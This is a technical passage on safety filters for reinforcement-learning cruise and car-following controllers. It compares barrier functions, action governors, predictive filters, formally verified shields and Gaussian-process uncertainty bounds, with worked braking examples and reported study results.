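This success depended on solving the worst case by hand, which is possible for two cars in one lane. Ames and colleagues left open how to compute force-limited barrier functions for general systems.

### A truck that learns to save fuel

Hailemichael and colleagues use a barrier filter to check the actions of a learner that controls a truck's torque and gears. Their safety limit is a minimum distance d₀, so the barrier function is h = d − d₀. This filter is harder to build than one for headway because the headway function contains the ego speed, which the torque changes directly, while the torque affects distance only through the speed. The rate of change of h is Δv, so a condition on that rate would not contain the torque.

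The study therefore uses an exponential barrier function, which places the condition on the second derivative of h. If w is the lead vehicle's acceleration, the truck's acceleration u has to satisfy

w − u ≥ −k₁·(d − d₀) − k₂·Δv

The filter chooses the torque nearest to the learner's proposal that meets this condition, after allowing for the truck's mass, air drag, rolling resistance and the slope of the road. The condition depends on the lead vehicle's acceleration, w, so the filter needs a measurement of w or a safe assumption about it.

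The gains k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 5 make the filter very conservative about closing speed. When both vehicles have the same acceleration, the left side of the condition is zero, so with 40 m of spare gap the truck can close at no more than 0.2 × 40 ÷ 5 = 1.6 m/s. This limit falls as the spare gap shrinks, and the truck needs about 17 s to use up the first 20 m. To approach a steady lead vehicle at a constant 10 m/s, it would need 250 m of spare gap, even though braking at 3 m/s² removes that closing speed within 17 m.

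This caution is needed because torque is limited. Hailemichael and colleagues note that barrier functions of this kind assume unbounded actions and may request more torque than the powertrain can deliver. They therefore choose the gains and test them in a simulated worst case. The heaviest truck starts at its highest speed on the steepest downhill road, with the learner requesting the highest possible torque and the lead vehicle braking as hard as it can. The filter then acts within the real torque limits. If the spare gap stays positive, they accept the gains; otherwise, they choose new ones. This test replaces the derivation that Ames and colleagues did by hand, but its reliability depends on how well the designer chooses the worst case.

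During training, the learner with the safety filter never crashed or came closer than the minimum distance. The study then compared it with a conventional PID controller and an unfiltered learner that received a penalty of 1 for coming too close and 10 for crashing. All three controlled a simulated 9-ton truck.

| Controller | Highway, miles per gallon | Highway, average gap | Urban, miles per gallon | Urban, average gap |
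|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.6 | 95 m | 6.8 | 42 m |
| Learner with filter | 9.3 | 74 m | 7.35 | 39 m |
| Learner with penalties | 9.31 | 73 m | 7.38 | 38 m |

The filtered learner outperformed the PID controller by 8.3% on the highway and 7.9% in the city. The penalty-trained version did very slightly better on both, so the saving came from learning, including the choice of higher gears, and not from the filter. The filter prevented crashes during training, before the penalties had any effect.

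These figures also show that a cautious filter can have very little effect on performance. In steady following, the closing speed is close to zero and the condition rarely matters. It would matter more in traffic where the truck often has to close up quickly. The lead vehicle in these tests followed standard driving cycles, and the simulation had no measurement noise. Noise could be a problem because the rule multiplies the measured closing speed by 5, so an error of 0.5 m/s shifts the permitted acceleration by 2.5 m/s².

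### Computation, models and conservatism

The governor and the barrier function perform the same task in each half-second, but they place different demands on the designer.

| | Robust action governor | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving | a computer calculates the unrecoverable sets | the designer finds a valid function |
| At each decision | a mixed-integer quadratic program, about 30 ms | a quadratic program with one safety condition |
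| Model of the vehicle | linear, with bounded disturbances | may be nonlinear, if the action enters linearly |
| Time | discrete steps | usually continuous |
| Safe set | the largest one, if the recursion has converged | often smaller than the largest |

The barrier filter needs much less computation than the governor. Ames and colleagues give a formula that solves their program when it has no force limits, and they cite similar programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale-model cars. The governor's 30 ms is also fast enough for car-following, so being slower is a disadvantage mainly on cheaper hardware or for machines that need faster control.

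The vehicle model matters more. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so the governor's linear model can account for it only if the designer treats the resulting error as part of the disturbance. This enlarges the disturbance set and shrinks the safe set. A barrier condition can include drag, slope and mass directly, as it does in the truck study.

On a digital controller, a barrier function written for continuous time can let the gap become too short between checks. Suppose the car is at a 1 s headway and travelling at the lead vehicle's speed. The condition allows it to hold that speed. If the lead vehicle then brakes at 1.5 m/s² until the next check half a second later, the gap will be 0.19 m too short. The governor checks the predicted next state, so it would have required the car to slow down at 0.3 m/s². Li and colleagues name this as an advantage of working in discrete time, although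 barrier functions also exist in that form. Discrete filters check only the ends of the steps, and Hsu and colleagues caution that the system must also be safe in between. In the car-following model, the gap can dip at most 0.14 m below the lower of two successive checked values, so a margin of that size is enough.

The governor does not restrict the learner until the next step could leave the safe set, and then it may change the command a lot, whereas a barrier filter with a low γ interferes earlier and more gently. After three full accelerations in the example, the governor requires braking at 1.6 m/s². The simple barrier rule with γ at 1 would require braking at 2.4 m/s² in the same state, but it would already have reduced the third acceleration, so the car would not have reached that state. Passengers may prefer the barrier filter's earlier, gentler corrections, even though it forbids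 some safe actions.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods more generally in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The computation needed to find the largest safe set on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function takes less computation, but it usually covers only part of that set and is hard to construct for nonlinear systems. They also note that an exact solution, once calculated, can itself serve as a barrier function. Either method can handle three state variables, but a car that steers among several others needs many more.

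### Checking a backup plan at every step

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating a large safe set in advance. It needs only a small one, the terminal set, in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe. For a 1 s headway limit and the acceleration limits of Li and colleagues, a suitable terminal set would be all states with a headway of at least 1 s and a closing speed of at most 3 m/s, because full braking can hold the car there. At each step, the method of Wabersich and Zeilinger proceeds as follows:

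1. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the system within its limits and ends in the terminal set, and whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's proposal.
2. If it finds one, the car carries out the first action, and the search starts again at the next step.
3. If it finds none, the car falls back on the remainder of the last successful plan.
4. If that plan has run out, the car is already in the terminal set, and the simple controller takes over.

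After the three full accelerations, the filter would find no valid plan that begins with a fourth, but it would find one that brakes at 1.6 m/s² for half a second and then at 3 m/s² for another second. This plan would bring the closing speed below 3 m/s even if the lead vehicle braked throughout. The filter would therefore issue the same command as the governor, without needing a stored set of unrecoverable states.

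Shortening the plan makes a predictive filter more cautious, whereas running fewer rounds of the recursion makes a governor less cautious. Ten steps of 0.5 s are enough to reduce a closing speed of up to 10.5 m/s to 3 m/s while the lead vehicle brakes. At higher closing speeds, a governor that stopped after ten rounds can treat an unsafe state as safe. A predictive filter with a ten-step plan instead rejects the action, even if the gap is enormous, because it finds no plan that reaches the terminal set in time. Longer plans reduce this conservatism but take longer to calculate.

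Schoellig and colleagues describe the trade-off as moving effort from calculating a set offline to searching for a plan online. For linear models with linear constraints, the search is a quadratic program. For nonlinear models, the search is harder, and a standard solver may miss a plan that exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger also account for model uncertainty by tightening the constraints along the plan, but they then guarantee safety only with a chosen probability.

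Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation because it involves no search. It simulates a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, from the state that the learner's action would lead to. If the backup policy would keep the car safe from there, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over at once. In the running example, the car would then brake at 3 m/s² when 1.6 m/s² was enough. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two related ones, backup control barrier functions and gatekeeper, by when each leaves the learner's action unchanged.

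All these filters need a way to handle states in which no permitted action meets the condition, for example after another car has cut in close ahead. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even small deviations from the model can cause a predictive filter to fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. It steers the system back to states where the original filter works. In cruise control, the car would brake to rebuild its gap, and the violation caused by the other driver would shrink with each step.

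*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) addressed fast driving because many earlier demonstrations had used small or nearly linear systems far from their physical limits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drift around bends. Their learner proposes the curvature of the path, and a filter that plans ten steps ahead adjusts it to keep the car within 1.5 m of the reference line. After training, the average deviation from the line was 26% smaller than with the same learner and no filter.

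Early in training, however, the filter corrected the learner heavily, and the car still strayed 5 m from the line, the distance at which the program ended the episode. The published filter has no terminal set, so a plan can end in a state from which the car will leave the track a moment later. Its model also assumes that the car's speed and rotation stay constant throughout the plan, but both vary when a car is learning to drift.

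## Shields backed by formal proof

A safety filter can fail if its rule is wrong, and people make mistakes when they derive rules by hand. The RSS distance formula came with a written proof, but it fails when the lead vehicle brakes more gently than the ego vehicle. A shield is a safety filter whose rule has been derived or checked by formal proof or by model checking, an exhaustive computer search of a model's behaviour. A theorem prover accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so any assumption the proof needs must be written down.

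### What a proof adds to testing

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) computed a cruise-control shield by simulation instead of proof. They divided the states into up to 1.5 million cells and simulated each action from a few evenly spaced points in every cell. The shield allows an action only if all its simulated outcomes land in safe cells. A driver that chose actions at random completed a million episodes under a shield of this kind without a violation. This gives 99% confidence that violations occur in no more than about 5 episodes in a million. More testing would lower that bound but could not bring it to zero.

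Covering every state in each cell takes far longer than sampling some of them. For the simpler problem of keeping a ball bouncing, sampling took 19 minutes and a rigorous calculation took 41 hours.

A symbolic proof covers all speeds and gaps at once, without dividing them into cells. It also covers the moments between decisions, which a filter working in discrete steps doesn't check. If the designer changes the braking limit, the same proof still applies, whereas Li and colleagues' governor would need a new set of polytopes.

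### A braking controller in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving claims about systems in which software makes decisions at intervals while the physical state changes continuously. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the example of a train that has to stop before a given point. The same model applies to a car approaching a stationary queue.

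The car is at position x with speed v, and the queue begins at position m. The car can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The model has four parts, in which a prime now means a rate of change:

- Start: x + v²/(2B) ≤ m, with A, B and T all positive
- Controller: a := −B ∪ (?G; a := A)
- Motion: x′ = v, v′ = a, for at most T seconds and only while v ≥ 0
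- Safety: x ≤ m

The sign ∪ means that the controller may take either option, and ?G means that the second option is available only if condition G is true. That condition is

x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ m

The first three terms give the car's position after T seconds of full acceleration, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. With A and B at 3 m/s² and T at 0.5 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 67 m to stop. It may accelerate only if the queue is at least 87 m away, and has to brake if the queue is between 67 m and 87 m away.

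The safety claim is

Start → [(Controller; Motion)*] Safety

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the car starts in a permitted state, it never passes m, whichever options the controller chooses and however long it drives.

No computer can try infinitely many runs, so the proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true from one decision to the next. Here the invariant is that the car can still stop in time:

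x + v²/(2B) ≤ m

The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that each cycle preserves it. It holds at the start because the starting condition includes it, and it implies safety because v²/(2B) is never negative. If the car brakes during a cycle, x grows at the rate v while v²/(2B) shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant. If the car accelerates, the sum grows, but condition G ensures that it is still at most m after T seconds. An engineer can carry out this proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for the logic.

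A proof about exact numbers may still not hold for a program that rounds them. In *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues narrowed this gap by proving the rounding arithmetic correct in a second theorem prover and building a verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports.

### The verified cruise controller

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved a controller safe behind a moving car. The lead vehicle may accelerate at up to A or brake at up to B whenever it likes. The follower can always brake at b or harder, and it may take up to ε seconds to react. It has a free choice of acceleration only if

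x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

where f marks the follower and l the lead vehicle. Otherwise it has to brake, or stand still if it has already stopped. The model needs the option of standing still because braking cannot continue below zero speed. Without it, the model would have no further runs once the car had stopped, and the claim about "every possible run" would hold for the trivial reason that nothing more could happen.

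This condition expands to the same distance that RSS gave six years later. The 2011 model also assumes B ≥ b, meaning that the lead vehicle's maximum braking is at least as hard as the follower's guaranteed braking. The proof needs this assumption. A suitable invariant is that the follower would stop behind the lead vehicle's stopping point. If the cars touched, the follower would be moving at least as fast as the lead vehicle. With B ≥ b, it would then need at least as much distance to stop, which contradicts the invariant. This step fails if the lead vehicle brakes more gently than the follower, which explains the RSS error.

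Loos and colleagues then extended the result from two cars to any number in a lane, to cars merging in and out, and to a motorway with any number of lanes. Local rules can conflict in such traffic. If two cars change lanes at once, one in front of a third car and one behind it, the third could be told to slow down and speed up at the same time. The proof is modular, so a designer can substitute another cruise controller that has been proved safe for two cars. The model assumes that the road is straight and that changes in acceleration take effect immediately.

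A longer reaction time makes the rule more cautious. With the emergency-braking values used earlier for RSS, doubling the reaction time from 0.5 s to 1 s raises the required gap at 20 m/s from 24 m to 41 m. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting trade-off for cars that exchange data by radio, where a longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive in time but lowers the maximum safe acceleration.

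### From the proof to a check on the learner

The controller in the proof is a set of permitted actions, so a learner can choose among them. At each decision, a program checks condition G using the measured position and speed, and removes acceleration from the options if G is false. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive such checks automatically from the model, along with a proof that each is correct.

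Mitsch and Platzer's controller monitor checks whether the model permits the chosen action, and their model monitor checks whether the car then moved as the equations predict. For example, a car braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s should, after half a second, have slowed to 18.5 m/s and travelled 9.6 m. Their prediction monitor checks whether the car will stay safe until the next decision.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, connected these monitors to a learner. Under their method, justified speculative control, each step runs as follows:

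1. The model monitor compares the last movement with the model.
2. If they agree, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If they disagree, the learner may choose any action.
4. The car acts, and the program updates the learner.

The shield provably keeps the learner out of unsafe states as long as the model is accurate, whichever learning algorithm the learner uses. It was tested with Q-learning on a simple cruise-control task. After training, each policy was run from about 12,800 starting states, excluding those in which even full braking could not prevent a crash.

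| Outcome after 100,000 training steps | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Steady following | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the proof guarantees, but the resulting policy fell behind the lead vehicle from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their learner fell behind less often than the ordinary one, but their counts show the opposite. It did follow steadily from more starting states than the ordinary learner, but still from under 4% of them, which is poor for a cruise controller. Driving performance depended on the learner, which used a basic algorithm on a coarse grid. The model is also simpler than the one from 2011. The follower sets the relative acceleration directly, which amounts to assuming that the lead vehicle holds its speed.

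### Shields that work from camera images

All these monitors need the cars' positions as numbers. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtains them from images. Before reinforcement learning begins, the method trains an object detector on synthetic pictures, made by pasting one image of each relevant object onto a background. The controller monitor uses the detected positions, while the learner receives the whole image. If the learner selects an unsafe action, the method replaces it with a random safe one.

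On a cruise-control task, the shielded learner had no safety violations in training and earned a reward of 967. The same algorithm without the shield had 13,983 violations and earned 529.

The safety proof rests on four assumptions:

- The detector's position error never exceeds a known bound.
- The car starts in a safe state, and every state it reaches by safe actions offers at least one more.
- The equations of motion cover what really happens.
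- The abstract model of the controller covers what the car does.

The bound on detector error is the hardest to defend outside a simulation. The test images were visually simple, with objects of constant size. A real car would also need the lead vehicle's speed. If a program calculates that speed from two positions measured 0.1 s apart, each up to 10 cm off, the result can be wrong by up to 2 m/s. The method also has no model monitor, so it can't detect when its equations no longer match how the vehicles actually move.

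### Fixed and updated shields

A shield fixed before training can limit a good learner's performance. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a system called REVEL, which combines a neural network with a simple backup controller and an invariant, a set of states in which the backup is provably safe. The car carries out the network's action if every possible result lies in that set, and otherwise the backup controller acts.

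As in Fang and colleagues' method, a poor backup leads to a small safe set. REVEL therefore alternates between two steps. It improves the network while keeping the shield fixed, then builds a new backup that imitates the improved driving as closely as it can while remaining provably safe, and computes a new invariant for it. The backup consists of a few linear formulas, each for its own region of states, because proofs about neural networks take too long. Existing tools failed to verify any of the study's networks within half an hour.

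In the study's cruise-control benchmark, a car must stay as close as possible behind a lead vehicle that can accelerate or brake at any time. A standard learner with a penalty for violations averaged 4 violations per training run, and constrained policy optimisation averaged 673. REVEL's proof rules out violations under the benchmark's model. In the plotted drives after training, both comparison learners crashed into the lead vehicle. The car with a fixed shield slowed down first, while the car with the updated shield closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash.

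Updating the shield took 56 s of computing on this benchmark, compared with 18 minutes for the network. On most of the other nine benchmarks, shield updates took up most of the training time. Updating the shield clearly improved performance on four of the ten benchmarks. Anderson and colleagues built the worst-case model of each environment by hand, and they list as a limitation that it stays fixed during learning.

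### A controller learned from human drivers

Formal verification can also show that a finished controller may be unsafe. In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) analysed a controller that imitates recorded motorway driving. They used SpaceEx, a model checker that computes a set containing every state the cars could reach, and it could not rule out a collision. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so the controller had never learned to brake hard. In the worst case, its formula used less than half of the available 4 m/s² of braking.

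Lin, Verwer and Dolan then added a rule that the car brakes fully whenever its headway falls below a threshold, such as 2 s on a motorway. They used SpaceEx to confirm that the controller with this rule never collides. They confirmed the same for a follower that otherwise accelerates at random, so the safety comes entirely from the rule. The learned controller still drove more like a human than a conventional controller did, and adding the rule hardly changed how closely it matched human driving.

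The motorway proof assumes that the lead vehicle never drives slower than 22 m/s. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 33 m/s, 66 m behind a car doing 22 m/s, when the 2 s rule takes effect. If the lead vehicle brakes to a halt at 4 m/s², it stops after 60 m, so the ego vehicle has 126 m in which to stop. Braking equally hard, the ego vehicle needs 136 m and crashes. The proof is correct for the traffic it models, but that doesn't include motorway queues.

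### Can a monitor detect a wrong model in time?

The main objection to all these shields is that the proof applies only to a model. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that any guarantee about the real world has preconditions, which can lie so deep in the model that even its makers overlook them. They prefer to prove only that the decision-making program never chooses an action that is unsafe according to the information it has. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three assumptions that often fail: that the system knows where the relevant objects are, that the designer knows what every road user might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate.

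The usual reply is that a model monitor detects the failure while the car is driving, but whether it does so in time depends on the failure.

If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the monitor may detect the problem too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the proof assumes braking at 6 m/s², but the car can manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road. At 20 m/s, the invariant lets the car come within 33 m of a stationary queue before it brakes, but the car needs 50 m to stop. Half a second after braking starts, the car has slowed by 2 m/s instead of 3 m/s, and the monitor raises the alarm. The car is already braking as hard as it can, so it still hits the queue at about 11.5 m/s. Earlier gentle braking would not have revealed the problem, because the car can brake at 2 m/s² on a wet road as well as on a dry one.

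A lead vehicle that brakes harder than the model allows is easier to handle. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the model assumes the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s². The lead vehicle instead brakes at 6 m/s², and the monitor detects this after half a second. If the ego vehicle then brakes at the cruise controller's limit of 3 m/s², it still crashes. If the alarm triggers emergency braking at 6 m/s², it stops 10 m behind the lead vehicle. Detection helps here because the ego vehicle can brake harder than the proof assumes.

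Measurement error makes detection slower. A model monitor that requires exact agreement would raise an alarm at every small radar error, so a practical monitor needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 m/s per half-second step, it never detects that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². In the wet-road example, a car with these brakes would hit the queue at 8 m/s without an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer guarantee that the fallback action comes early enough only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without a known limit, the alarm triggers the earliest possible response, which may be too late. A designer who knows that braking could fall to 4 m/s² can put that figure into the original model, so that the car starts braking 50 m from the queue instead of 33 m, and the guarantee then depends on the new figure. A monitor is most useful against deviations that nobody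 anticipated, but it doesn't guarantee that the response to them will come early enough.

The monitoring methods also differ in what they do after an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer switch to a fail-safe action from the verified model, which in car-following would normally be braking. Fulton and Platzer let the learner choose any action, arguing that a wrong model no longer justifies restricting the learner. This is hard to defend when a car is closing on another, because braking remains the best way to avoid a collision with the car in front even if the model is wrong about how strongly the brakes work.

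Fulton and Platzer tested their approach with a disturbance that moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. Of the 12,800 starting states, 3 to 7 led to crashes under the policies trained with monitors, compared with more than 10,500 under ordinary Q-learning. They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes. With the disturbance probability at 50%, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34, a difference too small to be conclusive. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the reward seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but called it "not a particularly principled approach". They would rather have the system work out why its prediction failed and build a corrected model with a new proof. Feng and colleagues instead loosen the shield's restrictions as measurements narrow the model's unknowns.

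## Safety when the model must be learned

Often nobody knows in advance how hard a car can brake on a wet road, and the car has to learn it while driving.

### Two roads that look alike

Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s on one of two roads. As in the wet-road example, its brakes can deliver up to 6 m/s² on the first road, where it can stop within 33 m, and up to 4 m/s² on the second, where it needs 50 m. The car has so far braked at no more than 2 m/s², so its readings would be the same on either road. If it waits until the queue is 35 m away and then brakes fully, it stops in time on the first road but hits the queue at 11 m/s on the second.

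The two roads give the learner the same readings until the car brakes hard, so it chooses late braking with the same probability, p, on both. On the second road, late braking causes a crash, so p is also the probability of a crash. A learner that never crashes there must have p = 0, so it never brakes late on the first road either and gives up whatever late braking would have gained. A better algorithm doesn't help, because it would get the same readings.

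Braking from 50 m is safe on both roads, but on a third, icy road that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car would need 200 m. Somebody has to rule out the icy road before the car sets off. Safety from the first step therefore requires prior knowledge of the worst case, even if the learner sacrifices performance.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a starker version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. Trying an untested action therefore risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing the high reward.

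*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) extends the argument to any agent that eventually performs as well as possible from its current situation, in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, and the paper proves that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

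The theorem's definition of success is odd for a car, because a crashed car counts as performing optimally if no other action would now do better. The theorem also covers only agents that have to cope with every computable environment, which a cruise controller doesn't need to do. Cohen and colleagues themselves mention self-driving car crashes as a problem that one could expect to disappear in practice as AI advances. The lesson for car-following is that the designer has to narrow the range of possible environments first.

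### Testing the premises

The argument holds only if gentle braking gives no information about hard braking, which depends on how the brakes respond. If they always deliver a fixed fraction of the commanded deceleration, a gentle test reveals the fraction, and the learner can calculate what hard braking will do. If they follow the command exactly until the tyres reach their limit of grip, a gentle test shows only that the limit is higher than the deceleration tested. For example, a test at 2 m/s² shows only that the car can stop within 100 m from 20 m/s.

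It also assumes that the learner can find out only through a dangerous trial, but the car could brake fully 60 m before the queue. After half a second, it would be travelling at 17 m/s on the first road and 18 m/s on the second, so the learner could tell them apart while the car still had room to stop on either. Choosing 60 m again relies on prior knowledge, because the car can stop in that distance only if its brakes deliver at least 3.3 m/s². A test on an empty road would avoid that assumption, provided nobody was following close behind. Either way, the result applies only to the stretch of road tested, and the next stretch may be icy.

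Another approach is to let the agent ask a human mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with no prior knowledge can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor, even when some mistakes are irreversible, if it asks for help in unfamiliar states. It asks less often over time. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Learning can be very slow under this guarantee. With three state variables, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T^(7/8), so halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about 256 times as many steps. The mentor provides knowledge that the designer would otherwise have to supply, but in a car the mentor would have to answer within a fraction of a second.

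*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, but it cannot explore safely if every input is far from anything familiar. A car at 20 m/s has no neutral way to abstain, because it keeps approaching the queue even if it commands no acceleration.

### How partial knowledge helps

The designer can start with incomplete knowledge. Suppose the brakes are certain to deliver at least 4 m/s² on the present road. The car can then start from a known safe region, in which it always begins to brake at least 50 m before the queue. If a full braking test there shows that the true figure is between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s², the car may then wait until 36 m before the queue. The test enlarges the safe region without requiring the car to leave the original one.

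A measurement made in one place is useful elsewhere only if the designer also knows a limit on how fast the unknown quantity can vary. Feng and colleagues use such a limit for a train on a track of unknown slope, and the same calculation works for a car on a hilly road. Suppose the car brakes at 4 m/s² on level road and a downhill slope reduces this by at most 1 m/s², which corresponds to a gradient of about 10%. Without measurements, the designer can assume only 3 m/s² and must allow 67 m for the car to stop from 20 m/s.

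Now suppose that the slope reduces the car's braking deceleration by 0.2 m/s² at its present position, and that this effect changes by at most 0.005 m/s² per metre. The car is already guaranteed to stop within 67 m, and over that distance the effect can grow to at most 0.53 m/s². The braking deceleration is therefore at least 3.47 m/s², which is enough to stop the car within 58 m. As the car moves at 20 m/s, the bound on the slope's effect loosens by 0.1 m/s² every second until the next measurement.

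### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from noisy samples and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is at each point. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use it to learn the error in a rough model of the car. The method has five steps:

1. The program subtracts the rough model's prediction from what the car actually did. The difference is one noisy sample of the error function.
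2. A kernel, a formula that the designer chooses, gives the similarity between any two states. Nearby states usually count as similar.
3. The program calculates an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for the state it is interested in.
4. It forms a band from μ − kσ to μ + kσ, where k sets the level of confidence.
5. The safety filter assumes the most dangerous value in the band.

The formulas for the third step are

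μ(s) = kₛᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₛᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kₛ

where y lists the measured errors, K holds the similarities among the measured states, kₛ lists their similarities to the new state s, k(s, s) is the variance before any measurement, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose the error, the amount by which the car accelerates more than commanded, depends only on speed. Before any measurement, the estimated error is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The similarity between speeds v and v′ is exp(−(v − v′)²/50), and the measurement noise is 0.1 m/s². The car then makes a single measurement, at 20 m/s, and finds an error of 0.5 m/s². The table gives the resulting two-standard-deviation bands. Its last column applies them to the simple barrier rule when a perfect model would permit an acceleration of 1 m/s².

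| Speed | Estimated error | Band | Highest permitted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.50 m/s² | 0.30 to 0.69 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
| 25 m/s | 0.30 m/s² | −1.29 to 1.89 m/s² | −0.89 m/s² |
| 35 m/s | 0.01 m/s² | −1.99 to 2.01 m/s² | −1.01 m/s² |

At 20 m/s the filter allows gentle acceleration. At 25 m/s it requires braking, although nothing suggests that the car is in danger. At 35 m/s the measurement has almost no effect. If the designer had started with a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s², the filter would require braking at about 4 m/s² in unfamiliar states, and a cruise controller that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² would have no permitted action in those states.

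More data narrow the band but take longer to process, because the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of samples. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep only the latest batch of about 1,000 samples.

### What "safe with probability at least 1 − δ" means

A band of two standard deviations contains the true value about 95% of the time at any one state. That is a weak guarantee for a car that makes 7,200 decisions an hour. If the band missed in 5% of them, the filter would rely on a false bound 360 times an hour. The misses would also cluster, because the error function is fixed. A band that misses it at 25 m/s will miss it every time the car drives at that speed, until new data correct the estimate.

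A guarantee for a whole run needs a band that contains the entire function at once. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a result of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, their band is correct in every state, for every action and after any number of measurements. They multiply the standard deviation by

β = B + σₙ·√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(n/δ)))

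where n is the number of state variables and Γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. B limits how large and how irregular the function can be, and the designer has to know it in advance. (With several unknown functions, the method takes the largest β.)

The δ therefore applies once to the whole learning process, not to each hour or decision. If the band is correct, the car stays safe for as long as the other assumptions hold. The theorem gives no guarantee when the band is wrong, though the car may still stay safe. If a manufacturer had 10,000 cars that each learned their own model with δ = 0.01, up to 100 of them, on average, might break the limit at some point.

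Making δ much smaller widens the band only slightly. With B = 2, σₙ = 0.1, Γ = 20 and two state variables, β is 2.73 for δ = 0.01 and 2.84 for δ = 0.000001, so a ten-thousandfold reduction in δ makes the band only 4% wider. Doubling B instead makes it 73% wider. A very small δ is therefore weak evidence that the car is safe, because δ accounts only for misleading noise and not for the chance that the designer chose the wrong B or kernel.

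### Car-following with a crude model

Cheng and colleagues combine the Gaussian process with a control barrier function and a standard reinforcement learner. At each step, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for every error in the band. If no permitted action satisfies it, the program can relax the condition, at a penalty as high as 10¹² per unit, and the car then violates the limit as little as possible. The program updates the model after each episode. It has no measurements during the first episode, so safety then depends on the rough model and the initial width of the band.

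The test simulated five cars in a line, with the learner controlling the fourth. The learner's reward favoured low fuel use and penalised gaps below 3 m, while the filter enforced a hard minimum of 2 m. The learner had access to every car's position, speed and acceleration, but its model omitted the drag on its own car and had the wrong values for how the neighbouring drivers react. Each car's acceleration also included random noise.

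Neither of the two learning algorithms tested ever broke the 2 m limit when the filter was used, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. The filter kept the car safe even with the algorithm that never learned to drive well.

The missing drag was a large error, equal to 3 m/s² at 30 m/s. It was partly harmless, because unexpected drag slows a car more than its model predicts, which protects the gap in front and endangers only the gap behind. The acceleration limits were also generous, since the simulated drivers could accelerate or brake at up to 100, apparently in m/s², or ten times gravity. A 2 m gap at 30 m/s is a headway of 0.07 s, which would be dangerous with real brakes.

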